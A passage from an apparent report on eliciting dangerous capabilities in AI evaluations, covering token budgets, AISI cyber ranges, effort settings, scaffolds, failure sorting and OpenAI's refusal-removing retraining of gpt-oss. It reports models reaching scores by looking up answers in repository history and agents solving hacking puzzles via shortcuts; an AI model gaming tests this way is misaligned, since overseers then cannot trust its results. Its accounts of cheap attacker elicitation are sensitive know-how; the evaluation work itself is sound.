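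McFadyen and colleagues also separated three ways a new model can beat an old one. It can solve tasks the old one could not (the researchers require at least two successes in five attempts), solve the same tasks more often, or solve them with fewer tokens. Most of the improvement between generations came from the first two. Token efficiency improved on four of six benchmarks.

Although newer models did better on average, AISI found that they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the collection. It cites work that was still forthcoming in July for this result. A tester therefore cannot assume that a new model will pass every task the old one passed, and needs to run those tasks again. If the old model is still on sale, an outside actor can use whichever model is better at his task.

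### Time horizons at two budgets

A token cap also changes the estimated time horizon. AISI calculated the horizon at 80% success on its cyber tasks, first counting only what each model achieved within 2.5 million tokens and then allowing 50 million. With the larger limit, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the estimate for the strongest models at the time rose from about 2 hours to about 14 hours.

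Progress also looks faster with a larger token budget, because newer models make better use of it. AISI had earlier estimated, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, that cyber time horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released in the year before the July report, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the 4.7-month estimate also held for that year, the larger budget would shorten the doubling time to about 2.9 months. The horizon would then grow 17-fold in twelve months instead of 6-fold, so a government that planned its safeguards around the slower trend would have them ready too late.

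AISI compared the time a skilled human needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it, across 78 of its own CTFs and 211 of METR's software tasks. Tokens rose as a power of human time, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens.

AISI's rule of thumb is that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. This is faster growth than the fitted law predicts, since under that law an hour-long task should need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. The comparison includes only tasks that some agent solved within the budget, so it leaves out the long tasks that need the most tokens. This may explain part of the discrepancy, because it would make the fitted curve too shallow. Epoch AI's MirrorCode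 test, in which models write their own working versions of existing programs, provides an example near the top of AISI's scale. One of the newer models got further than its predecessors by using up to a billion tokens on work that would take a human engineer weeks.

A tester can use the law to find budgets that are clearly too small, but a sufficient budget doesn't guarantee success. If tokens were the only constraint, multiplying the budget by 20 should multiply the horizon by at least 20. AISI's estimates rose only 6- or 7-fold, so something other than the token cap was evidently also stopping the models from succeeding 80% of the time on the longer tasks.

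### Cyber ranges

A token limit can completely hide a capability, as results from The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated company network, show. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who limited each attempt to 10 million, a generous amount by 2025 standards, would have reported no completed attacks, however many attempts they ran.

More tokens did not help every model equally. McFadyen and colleagues found that three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had stalled at a low level. The newest, a later version of Mythos Preview than the one AISI first tested, had levelled off after completing most of the steps. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, this later version finished the range in six of ten attempts, against three of ten for the earlier one. The difference could easily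 be luck, because with nine successes in twenty attempts overall, two equally good versions would differ by three or more about 37% of the time. The results on Cooling Tower, an industrial range, are stronger evidence of improvement, because the later version solved it in three of ten attempts and the earlier version had failed to solve it.

AISI then built harder ranges. The Last Ones had weaknesses that its designers had planted for the model to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had no planted route, and that its network went through the kind of security review a careful company would commission. AISI took five months to design, build and secure the range with help from the security firm SpecterOps, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

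OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the task in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

If the runs were independent, 12 successes in 12 runs imply a success rate of at least 78%, at 95% confidence. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is slightly less certain because it excludes unfinished runs, which inflates the success rate if those were the runs in which the model was making slow progress. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Without the error, the models might have needed longer or failed more often, so the runs show only what they can do from that starting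 position, not from a weaker one.

Each of AISI's runs in March cost less than $60. If testers had stopped each Zero Energy run at $60, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra would each have failed at least half the time. Both would have seemed to get through a hardened network only sometimes, though they did so in every completed run.

Sol's failures are easier to interpret than most because the later models succeeded every time on the same range, so neither the range nor the setup made success impossible. A larger budget might still have helped Sol.

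### When the tests become too easy

Zero Energy can no longer measure how much better the next model is, because GPT-6.2 Astra reached the maximum score of 12 out of 12 in tests from 10 to 13 November. The range had taken five months to build. Constantin quotes Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, as saying he had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Cotra, who works at METR, reports METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks at 50% success. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, or from most of a working day to more than a working week. The model had solved nearly every task in the collection, and METR had few very long tasks with which to find its limit. For many of those, METR had guessed how long a human would take instead of timing one.

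METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The exponential trend continued on tasks that a program can check, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

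AISI would expect extra compute to help least on judgement tasks, because the model gets no clear signal that it has gone wrong. These tasks also take the most work to test. A program can score thousands of hacking attempts overnight, but staff have to read and mark each attempt at a judgement task. Drawing one curve for one such task, with five repeats at each of ten compute budgets, requires them to mark fifty pieces of work.

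### Compute beyond what training used

Testers could more easily choose a compute budget if they knew the point past which more compute cannot improve a model's performance. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Tillman (2026) argues that some models had such a point and that newer ones may not.

Developers train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check, and reward correct answers. A model that never used more than 100,000 tokens on a practice problem may gain nothing from using more after training. Tillman thinks early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 were like this. Other models may keep improving at a million or a billion tokens, far more than they used on any problem in training. Tillman calls this compute extrapolation and believes developers began to master it only in the year before November 2026, perhaps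 only in some fields.

A single enormous practice problem would teach a model little, so he does not measure from the very largest. He sets the boundary, N, at the size below which 99% of all training compute was spent, counting compute per problem. Two quantities then describe what happens beyond it. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope, p, compares the gains past N with those that the earlier trend would predict. If f is the curve fitted to budgets up to N, performance at a larger budget x is

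f(N) + p × [f(x) − f(N)].

Suppose a model scores 40% at an N of 1 million tokens and had been gaining 5 points per doubling. At 16 million tokens, four doublings later, it would score 60% if that trend continued. With a slope of 0.5, it gains only half as much per doubling and scores 50%. With a ceiling of 20, it stops improving at 20 times N, or 20 million tokens. Tillman suspects that many models have no absolute ceiling, or one between a thousand and a million times N.

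If a model cannot extrapolate, its developer could tell testers what N is, and a run of that length would show nearly everything a longer run could, though not what restarts or a new scaffold could add. A model that extrapolates has no such stopping point, so Tillman thinks compute extrapolation makes tests for dangerous capability much harder. He also expects the ceiling and slope to improve as developers get better at managing long runs and dividing work among many agents.

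AISI and Irregular found that models from November 2025 onwards could use far larger budgets. This fits his account, but it fits equally well with a more ordinary explanation, that developers trained the newer models on longer problems and so raised N. Outsiders cannot tell which is right because they do not know how much compute each practice problem used. Only the developer has that figure, and it affects whether the straight line for AISI's hypothetical model, which runs from 2 million to 50 million tokens, would continue, bend or stop at the next doubling.

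### Higher effort settings

Many models now have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. Unlike a token cap, it changes how the model works from the first step, so each setting needs its own runs, and the score can fall as effort increases, which can't happen on a cumulative curve.

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models at several effort settings on four benchmarks. The models usually solved more tasks overall at higher effort, but on the command-line and software benchmarks they often failed tasks they had solved at lower effort. On TerminalBench, moving GPT-5.6 Sol from "high" to "extra high" led it to solve five new tasks but fail eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89.

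Chance explains well enough why the model solved some tasks at the lower effort setting but failed them at the higher one. Sun and colleagues ran each of these tasks only once per setting. A model that solves a task half the time at either setting will succeed at the lower one and fail at the higher one in a quarter of such comparisons. When the researchers ran each task four times on another benchmark, they found reversals at about the rate expected from chance. They do not claim that higher effort lowers the probability of success on any given task.

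The reversals still matter to a tester, because an outside actor can try both settings and keep whatever works. Together, the two settings solved 81 of the 89 tasks, but a tester who runs only "extra high", assuming it solves everything the lower settings do, will report 73. Sun and colleagues found that starting at the lowest setting and moving up only when a check showed failure did at least as well as always using the top setting, on every model and benchmark. It was also cheaper for most of the closed models. On tasks that a model could solve at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

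More thinking sometimes seems to lower a model's score. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, compared models at low and high effort on the same 200 questions. Sol's score rose from 59.5% to 74%, but Gemini's fell from 15.5% to 8% (from 31 correct answers to 16), a bigger drop than chance would usually produce. The paper suggests that a model that looks longer may notice more details and misread them, and that these errors then spread through the rest of its reasoning.

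Higher effort can also raise a score because the model looks up answers more often. The original version of SWE-Bench Pro gave the model access to each program's history, which included the correct repair. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the repair on 16% of tasks at low effort and on 75% at "extra high". When they removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at "extra high" fell from 77% to 59%. Score gains from looking up answers do not count towards a lower bound on skill, and a tester can detect them only by reading the records of the runs.

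## Experiments that vary prompts, tools and agent design

More compute helps only if the agent uses it well, which depends on the prompts, tools and working loop around the model. Researchers can test the effect of these parts by changing them while keeping the model and tasks fixed. METR published an early attempt at this in March 2024.

### METR's 2024 experiment

METR assembled 195 tasks that it expected agents of the time to find moderately easy, such as programming puzzles, repairs to broken servers, estimation problems and science questions. Only two of them, worth 2% of the score, were hacking tasks. METR then put successive versions of GPT-4 into a basic agent that could do little more than run code. The version that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions solved 5% of the tasks, and the version released in June 2023 solved 30%. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's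 most elaborate agent produced a gain of about the same size.

METR then kept the June 2023 model and improved the agent. It added tools for editing files, browsing and viewing images, and fixed weak points in the code. In the final version, the model proposed eight actions at every step and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked one. These changes raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Two public agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct (a simple loop of reasoning and acting), did noticeably worse than METR's basic agent with the same model. Scores had levelled off within the token limit, so the limit does not explain the small gain.

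METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model much more capable once its developer has trained it competently to act as an agent. The results support only a weaker conclusion, because each success rate is uncertain by about 6 points either way. If those errors were independent, the true gain could be anywhere from zero to about 16 points. The real range is probably narrower because METR ran both agents on the same tasks, but a gain well above 8 points would not have been surprising.

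METR also listed reasons its estimates might be too high. It had picked tasks partly because it expected these particular agents to perform differently on them, which exaggerates the differences between the agents. It had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, and better prompts would have shrunk the apparent effect of OpenAI's training. The estimates could also be too low. Developers have probably tuned their models more for everyday tasks than for dangerous ones, so there may be more easy improvements left to make on dangerous tasks. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and it didn't try some obvious techniques, such as training the model on human demonstrations.

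A few months earlier, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, had measured such improvements by how much more training compute a model would need to perform as well without them. Most of the techniques they reviewed were equivalent to increasing training compute more than 5 times, and some more than 20 times. On a mathematics benchmark, having a second model choose the best of 100 answers was equivalent to an increase of more than 26 times, though it took 200 times as much compute to run. They worked from other people's published results, so the individual estimates are rough, and they left out the cost of human labour. They also recommended a safety margin, which they called a "safety buffer".

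### What an attacker could do with $36

METR's experiment measured how much testers could improve an agent. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker could improve one on a small budget, without help from an expert or a stronger model. The Princeton-led team used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in a scaffold that New York University researchers had built for capture-the-flag hacking competitions. They tested the agent mainly on 36 puzzles from one such competition for high-school students, and used another 54 from the same competition for practice. Before any improvements, the agent solved 58% of the test puzzles with one attempt of up to 20 turns at each.

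They tried five ways of improving it:

- They gave the agent up to ten attempts at each puzzle.
- They allowed up to 30 turns in an attempt. This helped, but the agent often got stuck repeating the same command.
- After each failed attempt, the model read the record and revised its own instructions for the next one. This took only one extra call to the model.
- They trained the model on its own successes. It solved practice puzzles in 33 runs, and they fine-tuned it on those runs.
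- The same model repeatedly redesigned the agent's workflow, using the scores of earlier designs on the practice puzzles.

Although the self-training was much smaller than OpenAI's later retraining of its own open-weight model, five passes through the 33 runs improved the model on the test puzzles at every number of attempts. After ten passes, the model did better on single attempts at the practice puzzles, but its attempts had become more alike, so it gained less from extra attempts. A tester who compares retrained models by pass@1 could therefore choose the one that is less useful to an attacker with many tries.

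Wei and colleagues then compared the methods on a budget of 8 hours on one H100, a chip for running AI models. Renting the chip for that long costs less than $36. Prompt refinement did best, raising the share of puzzles solved from the baseline's 58% to at least 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%. That is about eight more puzzles out of 36.

Part of that gain comes from extra attempts, because the baseline allows one attempt (pass@1) and the best result allows several (pass@k). If every puzzle had the same 58% chance, one more independent attempt would raise the success rate to 1 − 0.42², or 82%, without any improvement to the agent. In practice a second attempt adds less, because some puzzles are much harder than others. Wei and colleagues report that refined prompts also did better than the same number of plain repeats, which is a fairer comparison.

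The size of that advantage is uncertain. For plain repeats, they ran each puzzle n = 12 times, counted the c successes, and calculated the chance that a random selection of k runs would include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. That averages out a good deal of luck. It does not work for refined prompts, because each attempt depends on the one before, so they had to count directly whether a series of attempts had succeeded. With 36 puzzles, one lucky series moves the score by almost 3 points. They also picked the best setting for each method by its score on the test puzzles, whereas an attacker would have to choose before he knew the result.

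Repeated attempts and prompt refinement both require a task that can be reset. On tasks that can't be reset, Wei and colleagues allowed one attempt and compared pass@1 scores. The attacker can prepare for these tasks only in advance, by self-training or redesigning the workflow. This requires practice tasks and many trial runs, which a budget of $36 hardly covers. The attacker can partly get around the one-attempt limit by studying the target and building a copy to practise on. Wei and colleagues recommend assessing risk separately for the two kinds of task. They also want testers to increase the number of attempts and turns until the score stops rising, and to show that it has.

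The $36 covers the chip but not the time of the people who wrote the software for refining prompts and redesigning workflows. An attacker who can download that software avoids most of the labour of inventing the method.

### Newer models in different scaffolds

Results from a 2023 model in a home-made agent may not apply to models that developers have trained heavily for agent work. Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's commercial programming agents, contain far more engineering than most research scaffolds. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex with those the same models reached in METR's own simpler scaffolds. Neither product did significantly better than METR's scaffolds. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold 50.7% of the time and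 Codex did so 14.5% of the time. Raising Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its result.

Other scaffolds make a large difference. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 39 CORE-Bench tasks with several combinations of model and scaffold. In each task, an agent has to reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data.

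| Scaffold | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, built for this benchmark | 51% | 100% |
| OpenCode, a general programming agent | 85% | 82% |
| The developer's own (Codex or Claude Code) | 95% | 92% |

Reasoning settings varied between some of these runs, and with 39 tasks, differences of a few points mean little. But at the same reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 solved 20 tasks in CORE-Agent and 37 in Codex. A tester who had tried CORE-Agent with Opus 4.6 would have had good reason to trust it, and would then have missed almost half of the tasks GPT-5.4 could solve.

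Some evidence suggests that stronger models depend less on their scaffolds. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), published scores for GPT-4o on a set of software repairs range from 23% to 39% across scaffolds, while those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73% to 78%. In *RIFT* (2026), which tests whether agents can rebuild interactive simulations, GPT-6 Astra kept working when the researchers cut its scaffold down to a single command-line tool.

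Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested the idea more directly and did not confirm it. GAIA consists of questions for a general assistant that require browsing and reading files. Starace preregistered the prediction that stronger models would show smaller differences between scaffolds, then ran five models in three scaffolds. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only 6 for GPT-5.5. The Opus gap excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as wrong answers. Some of the gap may also come from the web tools, because the scaffold in which Opus did worst had a different browser from the other two.

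Scaffolds usually make less difference among competent programming agents. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 software tasks. Changing the scaffold moved the score by less than 2 points for two of the models and by 7.5 points for the third. Scaffolds accounted for 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for models and 32% for tasks. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports differences of at most 8 points between scaffolds, but finds that one scaffold can use up to 40 times as many tokens as another for each task solved. Under a fixed token cap, that gap in token use could easily lead to a gap in scores.

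Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed a public leaderboard of agents and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. After they controlled for the benchmark and the price of a run, scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance than models did. The two analyses measured different things. Gundlach and colleagues mostly compared specialised scaffolds with one general-purpose scaffold at equal price, so a scaffold that wastes money counts as a bad one. Dan and colleagues compared three general programming agents on tasks that the models solved at least 84% of the time, so the choice of scaffold could make little difference. A scaffold can work well with one model and badly with the next, so its record with earlier models gives a tester only weak evidence of how well it will work with a new one.

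Testing a model in a second scaffold is an obvious precaution. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) goes further and argues that the best agent for hacking tasks combines several scaffolds that make up for each other's failures. But running a task in two scaffolds also gives the model two attempts. In Dan and colleagues' data, the model GLM-5.3 solved 614 tasks in one scaffold, 620 in another, and 635 in at least one of them. About 65% of the variation in their experiment was between runs of the same task with the same model and scaffold, so a second attempt in the better scaffold might have solved just as many. To tell whether combining scaffolds helps, testers have to compare the combination with the same number of attempts in the best single scaffold.

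### Deciding which failures count

A tester who cannot build every improvement can read the failed runs and judge which failures somebody else would easily fix. Under METR's 2024 guidelines, a failure is "spurious" if it has a simple fix that would work on almost any task. Examples include refusals and bugs that cut off the instructions. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, such as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. A "tradeoff" is a failure that is easy to fix for one kind of task, but the fix would cause trouble on others. For example, an agent might check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Checking less would improve its performance on a long task but worsen it on a task where a small error means failure.

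The tester first runs the agent on practice tasks and repairs it until no major type of failure is left, or until the five most important causes are fixed and new ones keep appearing. The tester then runs the agent on the test tasks. If a run fails for a spurious reason, the tester can repair the fault and restart the run, correct the mistake and let the run continue, or count the run as a success. Real failures are counted as failures. The tester may treat trade-offs as spurious, or try to fix them on the practice tasks and count any that remain as real failures.

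This replaces some of the elicitation work, because the tester credits the model with the effect of a repair without making it. An attacker with a year to work would presumably make the repair. METR's reasoning is sound, but it relies on somebody sorting the failures correctly. METR calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses", and it had not checked whether the categories match real differences in how easily failures can be fixed.

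Counting refused runs as full successes can overstate what a model can do. If a model refuses the freight-company puzzle at the start, counting that run as a success assumes, without evidence, that it would have found the flaw in the source code. Suppose 40 of 100 runs succeed, 40 fail after a real attempt and 20 end in a refusal. The score is 40% if refusals count as failures and 60% if they count as successes. If the model would have succeeded as often in the refused runs as in the others, the correct score is 50%, and it is lower if the model tends to refuse the hardest tasks. Rerunning the 20 with a helpful-only model would settle this, but the tester may not have access to one. Still, for a release decision, overestimating capability is safer than underestimating it.

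The opposite mistake, labelling a failure "real" when better tools could fix it, is more worrying. METR's 2024 examples of real failures include difficulty condensing a long task's history to fit what the model can process at once. By March 2026, AISI and Irregular had tools that did this well enough for very long runs on large token budgets. A failure with no obvious fix one year may be solved by a standard component two years later, and an attacker can add that component to an old open-weight model.

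The CORE-Bench results suggest that the label can also be wrong at the time of the test. Nadgir and colleagues classified 56 failures by cause, and the most common, with 18 cases, was that the agent had computed the wrong quantity. That looks very much like a lack of skill. Yet 14 of the 18 happened in CORE-Agent, the scaffold in which GPT-5.4 did so badly, and only 2 in Codex. This is not a clean comparison, because the scaffolds did not all run the same models. Still, a tester who had only the CORE-Agent records could reasonably have called these failures real, even though most of GPT-5.4's failures disappeared in Codex. METR advises testers to check their procedure on a well-understood reference model, but CORE-Agent would have passed that check perfectly if the reference had been Opus 4.6.

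When every model fails a task, the task may be broken rather than beyond their ability. Dan and colleagues reviewed the 731 public tasks in the original SWE-Bench Pro and repaired or removed 480 of them. In one, the hidden test required an application's name to be "Sample", while agents that followed the instructions reported "Sample.app". No system had ever solved it, but all five systems in a later comparison did once the instructions mentioned the missing step. The 27 tasks with repaired instructions included 18 that every earlier system had failed.

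Sorting failures properly takes a lot of work. Dan and colleagues had AI systems and a human auditor flag 200 suspicious tasks, then paid 23 engineers for 404 hours of review, or about two hours per task. The engineers rejected the complaints against 45 of the tasks. Under METR's guidelines, testers should write an explanation of every failed run so that an outsider can check the sorting. That was manageable for short runs in 2024 but is a serious burden with runs of 50 million tokens, and testers now use models for much of the reading.

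Successful runs need the same scrutiny as failed ones. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) separates hacking runs in which the agent demonstrated an attack from those in which it looked the flag up or obtained it without a visible exploit. Nadgir and colleagues found shortcuts in 20 of the original 45 CORE-Bench tasks. METR's guidelines tell testers to look for memorised solutions and suspiciously high scores, but a tester who reads only the failed runs can only raise the score, so the result is no longer a safe lower bound.

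Researchers could test METR's categories directly by sorting the failures, working on the agent for another month, and counting how many of the "real" failures go away. If few went away, testers could stop early with some confidence. METR's guidelines suggest a related check, in which a second team tries to improve substantially on the first team's score.

### How much a working day adds

There seems to be no published experiment that plots a model's score against the number of days testers worked on it, although AISI and others can plot scores against tokens. Testers deciding whether to stop need to know what another week of work would add. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* notes that a pass rate alone does not show the return on each extra unit of engineering effort.

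The closest thing to a standard method is the structured protocol AISI published in July 2025 in its *Science of Evaluations* series. Researchers following it fix a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test data out of the development work and report the techniques that failed as well as those that worked. Any estimate of working time needs those failures, because it should include the time spent on them. AISI also wants to match elicitation to the skill, knowledge and computing power of particular attackers. Its account of the protocol has no figures on how scores rise with effort.

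Some papers record how much time went into building the agents. METR's time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports two to three engineer-weeks of development on agents for OpenAI's o1 and for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All other models used the same scaffolding with minor changes at most. The original Sonnet reached a time horizon of about 18 minutes. The updated version reached 29 minutes with little work of its own, though it may have benefited from what METR had built for the original. METR did not publish what the agents scored before the work began or after the first week, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came early.

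Claude Code and Codex allow a cruder comparison. Their developers have put far more labour into them than METR put into its scaffolds, but METR measured no benefit for Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. Anthropic and OpenAI designed these products for a user who checks in on the work, and this affected how the models behaved in the test. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help to a user who did not exist. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed its plan to the end, found that the result was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR thinks minor changes, such as prompts that discourage giving up early, might bring a moderate improvement. The lack of measured benefit could mean that returns diminish quickly once a scaffold is competent, but it could also mean that a few days spent adapting a scaffold to the test would help more than years spent developing it for another purpose.

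A proper experiment on the effect of testers' labour would give several teams the same model and practice tasks, save each team's agent at the end of every day, and later run all the saved agents on tasks that no team had seen. One team would not be enough, because it could find its best idea early or late by chance. The tokens per attempt would have to stay fixed to separate the effect of labour from that of compute. The experiment would also need repeating with at least one other model, because GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 responded so differently to the same scaffold. There is even less evidence for biology. METR's 2024 tasks included 50 difficult science questions, but none of these experiments varied the agent design on a test of help with laboratory work.

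Models can now do part of the engineering themselves, which makes effort easier to measure. In the Princeton-led study, the model repeatedly redesigned its own workflow, and its score was plotted against rounds of redesign. The score rose overall but varied so much between rounds that the result of any single round was not very informative. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a system by Lin and colleagues that starts with a bare command-line agent and revises it automatically. Long-term memory added 5.6 points on a set of software repairs and better tools added 3.3, while the revised system prompt on its own lowered the score by 2.3. Testers who use their few days to reword prompts may be working on the least productive part of the agent.

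## Experiments that let the tester retrain the model

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which prompts and tools do not. A tester who can fine-tune the model can stop it refusing, teach it to use a tool such as a web browser well, or supply knowledge it never learned. The effort required differs greatly. A short round of training usually removes refusals, but to add missing knowledge, someone has to collect text that contains it.

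Testers retrain models in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model to imitate examples of good answers, called demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but the tester must be able to score the attempts, and the model must succeed at least occasionally.

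### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI staff tried to make the open-weight model gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before its release in 2025. Developers of earlier open-weight models had reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about a model that anyone can retrain.

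The assumed attacker had machine-learning expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure US dollar compute budget. He could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To estimate what he could achieve, the team applied OpenAI's best reinforcement-learning methods to gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two versions.

The testers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its score on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions.

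For biology, the researchers continued the reinforcement learning with a web browser, because browsing had raised scores on biological risk tests in earlier work at OpenAI. They also gave the model extra training in finding errors in laboratory protocols, the task on which it had trailed human experts most in early trials.

Biology scores rose substantially on many tests. The clearest case was a set of long-form questions about the stages of making a biological weapon. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, and the retrained model passed the expert baseline of about 20%. The retrained model still fell short of the experts at finding errors in protocols, despite the extra training. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to compliance and the browsing tool. A tester with a helpful-only model and a good browser might therefore have seen much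 of the same improvement without training the model specifically on biology.

They also tried majority voting, in which the model answers a multiple-choice question many times and only its most common answer is scored. This did not improve the biology scores. Voting is a much weaker use of extra attempts than picking out the one that worked. If a model picks the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten attempts is right, but collecting more votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

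For cyberattacks, the team trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles from high-school, college and unclassified competitions and kept professional-level puzzles for the final test. The model could browse the web, except for pages with solutions. Its score on the professional puzzles rose slightly but stayed within the error bars of the original score. On five small cyber ranges, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

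Removing refusals and letting the model browse had helped most in biology, but they made little difference in hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks. The retrained model did not try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as an agent, and Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that hacking practice added little.

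They also trained the model to imitate successful runs by a stronger internal model, and had gpt-oss propose several actions at each step and choose the best. None of the extra methods added more than four percentage points.

That left repeated attempts. Wallace and colleagues fitted the success rate on the professional puzzles to

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the chance of success in one attempt and α allows for attempts that resemble each other. If α is 1, this is the ordinary formula for independent attempts. A smaller α makes each extra attempt worth less. They estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the set.

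If p were 20%, seven independent tries would be enough to reach a 75% success rate. For the same model to need 367 tries, α would have to be about 0.31, and doubling the tries to 734 would then raise the success rate only to about 82%. The estimate also depends on the choice of formula. This one always approaches 100% as the number of tries grows, so it cannot represent a puzzle that the model will never solve. Wallace and colleagues think that a well-funded actor could make hundreds of tries when searching a copy of some software for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter someone who wanted to stay hidden on a live system.

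OpenAI used these results in deciding to release the model. The retrained gpt-oss did worse on nearly all of the company's own tests than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. On four outside biology tests from the non-profit SecureBio, retrained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with browsing. Wallace and colleagues had not retrained the rival open-weight models, so the comparison probably understated what those models could do and overstated what gpt-oss would add.

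They also list reasons why they may have undershot the model's maximum capability:

- Their training data were small in scale and covered the relevant skills unevenly. The hacking puzzles included plenty of cryptography but no previously unknown flaws in real software.
- Their scaffolds were simple. Other researchers had improved results by having one agent delegate work to others, and specialist hacking software might also have helped.
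- They did not restore the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Many harmful capabilities depend on knowledge, which reinforcement learning does little to supply.

Another reason for caution is that "seven figures" describes the imagined attacker's budget. Wallace and colleagues do not report how capability changed with spending, so their results do not show what a budget ten times smaller or larger would have achieved. The zero on the cyber ranges is also weak evidence about newer models, because reinforcement learning has many more partial successes to reward when a model already completes part of an attack, as many did by 2026.

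### Why a $36 budget seemed to achieve more

The Princeton-led study of hacking agents by Wei and colleagues appears to contradict this result. Its agent improved greatly with less than $36 of compute, whereas OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least 28,000 times as much money and found hacking gains too small to distinguish from chance.

| | Princeton-led study | OpenAI's study |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, from 2024 | gpt-oss-120b, from 2025 |
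| Assumed compute budget | Under $36 | At least $1 million |
| Practice puzzles | 54, from the same competition as the test | 264, mostly easier than the test |
| Test puzzles | 36, high-school level | Professional level |
| Attempts behind the starting score | 1 | 12 |
| Change in score | From 58% to at least 81% | Within the error bars |

The number of attempts probably accounts for much of the difference. Part of the gain in the Princeton-led study came from extra attempts, whereas Wallace and colleagues computed pass@12 both before and after retraining, so their starting score already included the benefit of repeated attempts. If retraining made the model more reliable on puzzles it could already solve but didn't enable it to solve new ones, pass@1 would rise clearly and pass@12 would barely change.

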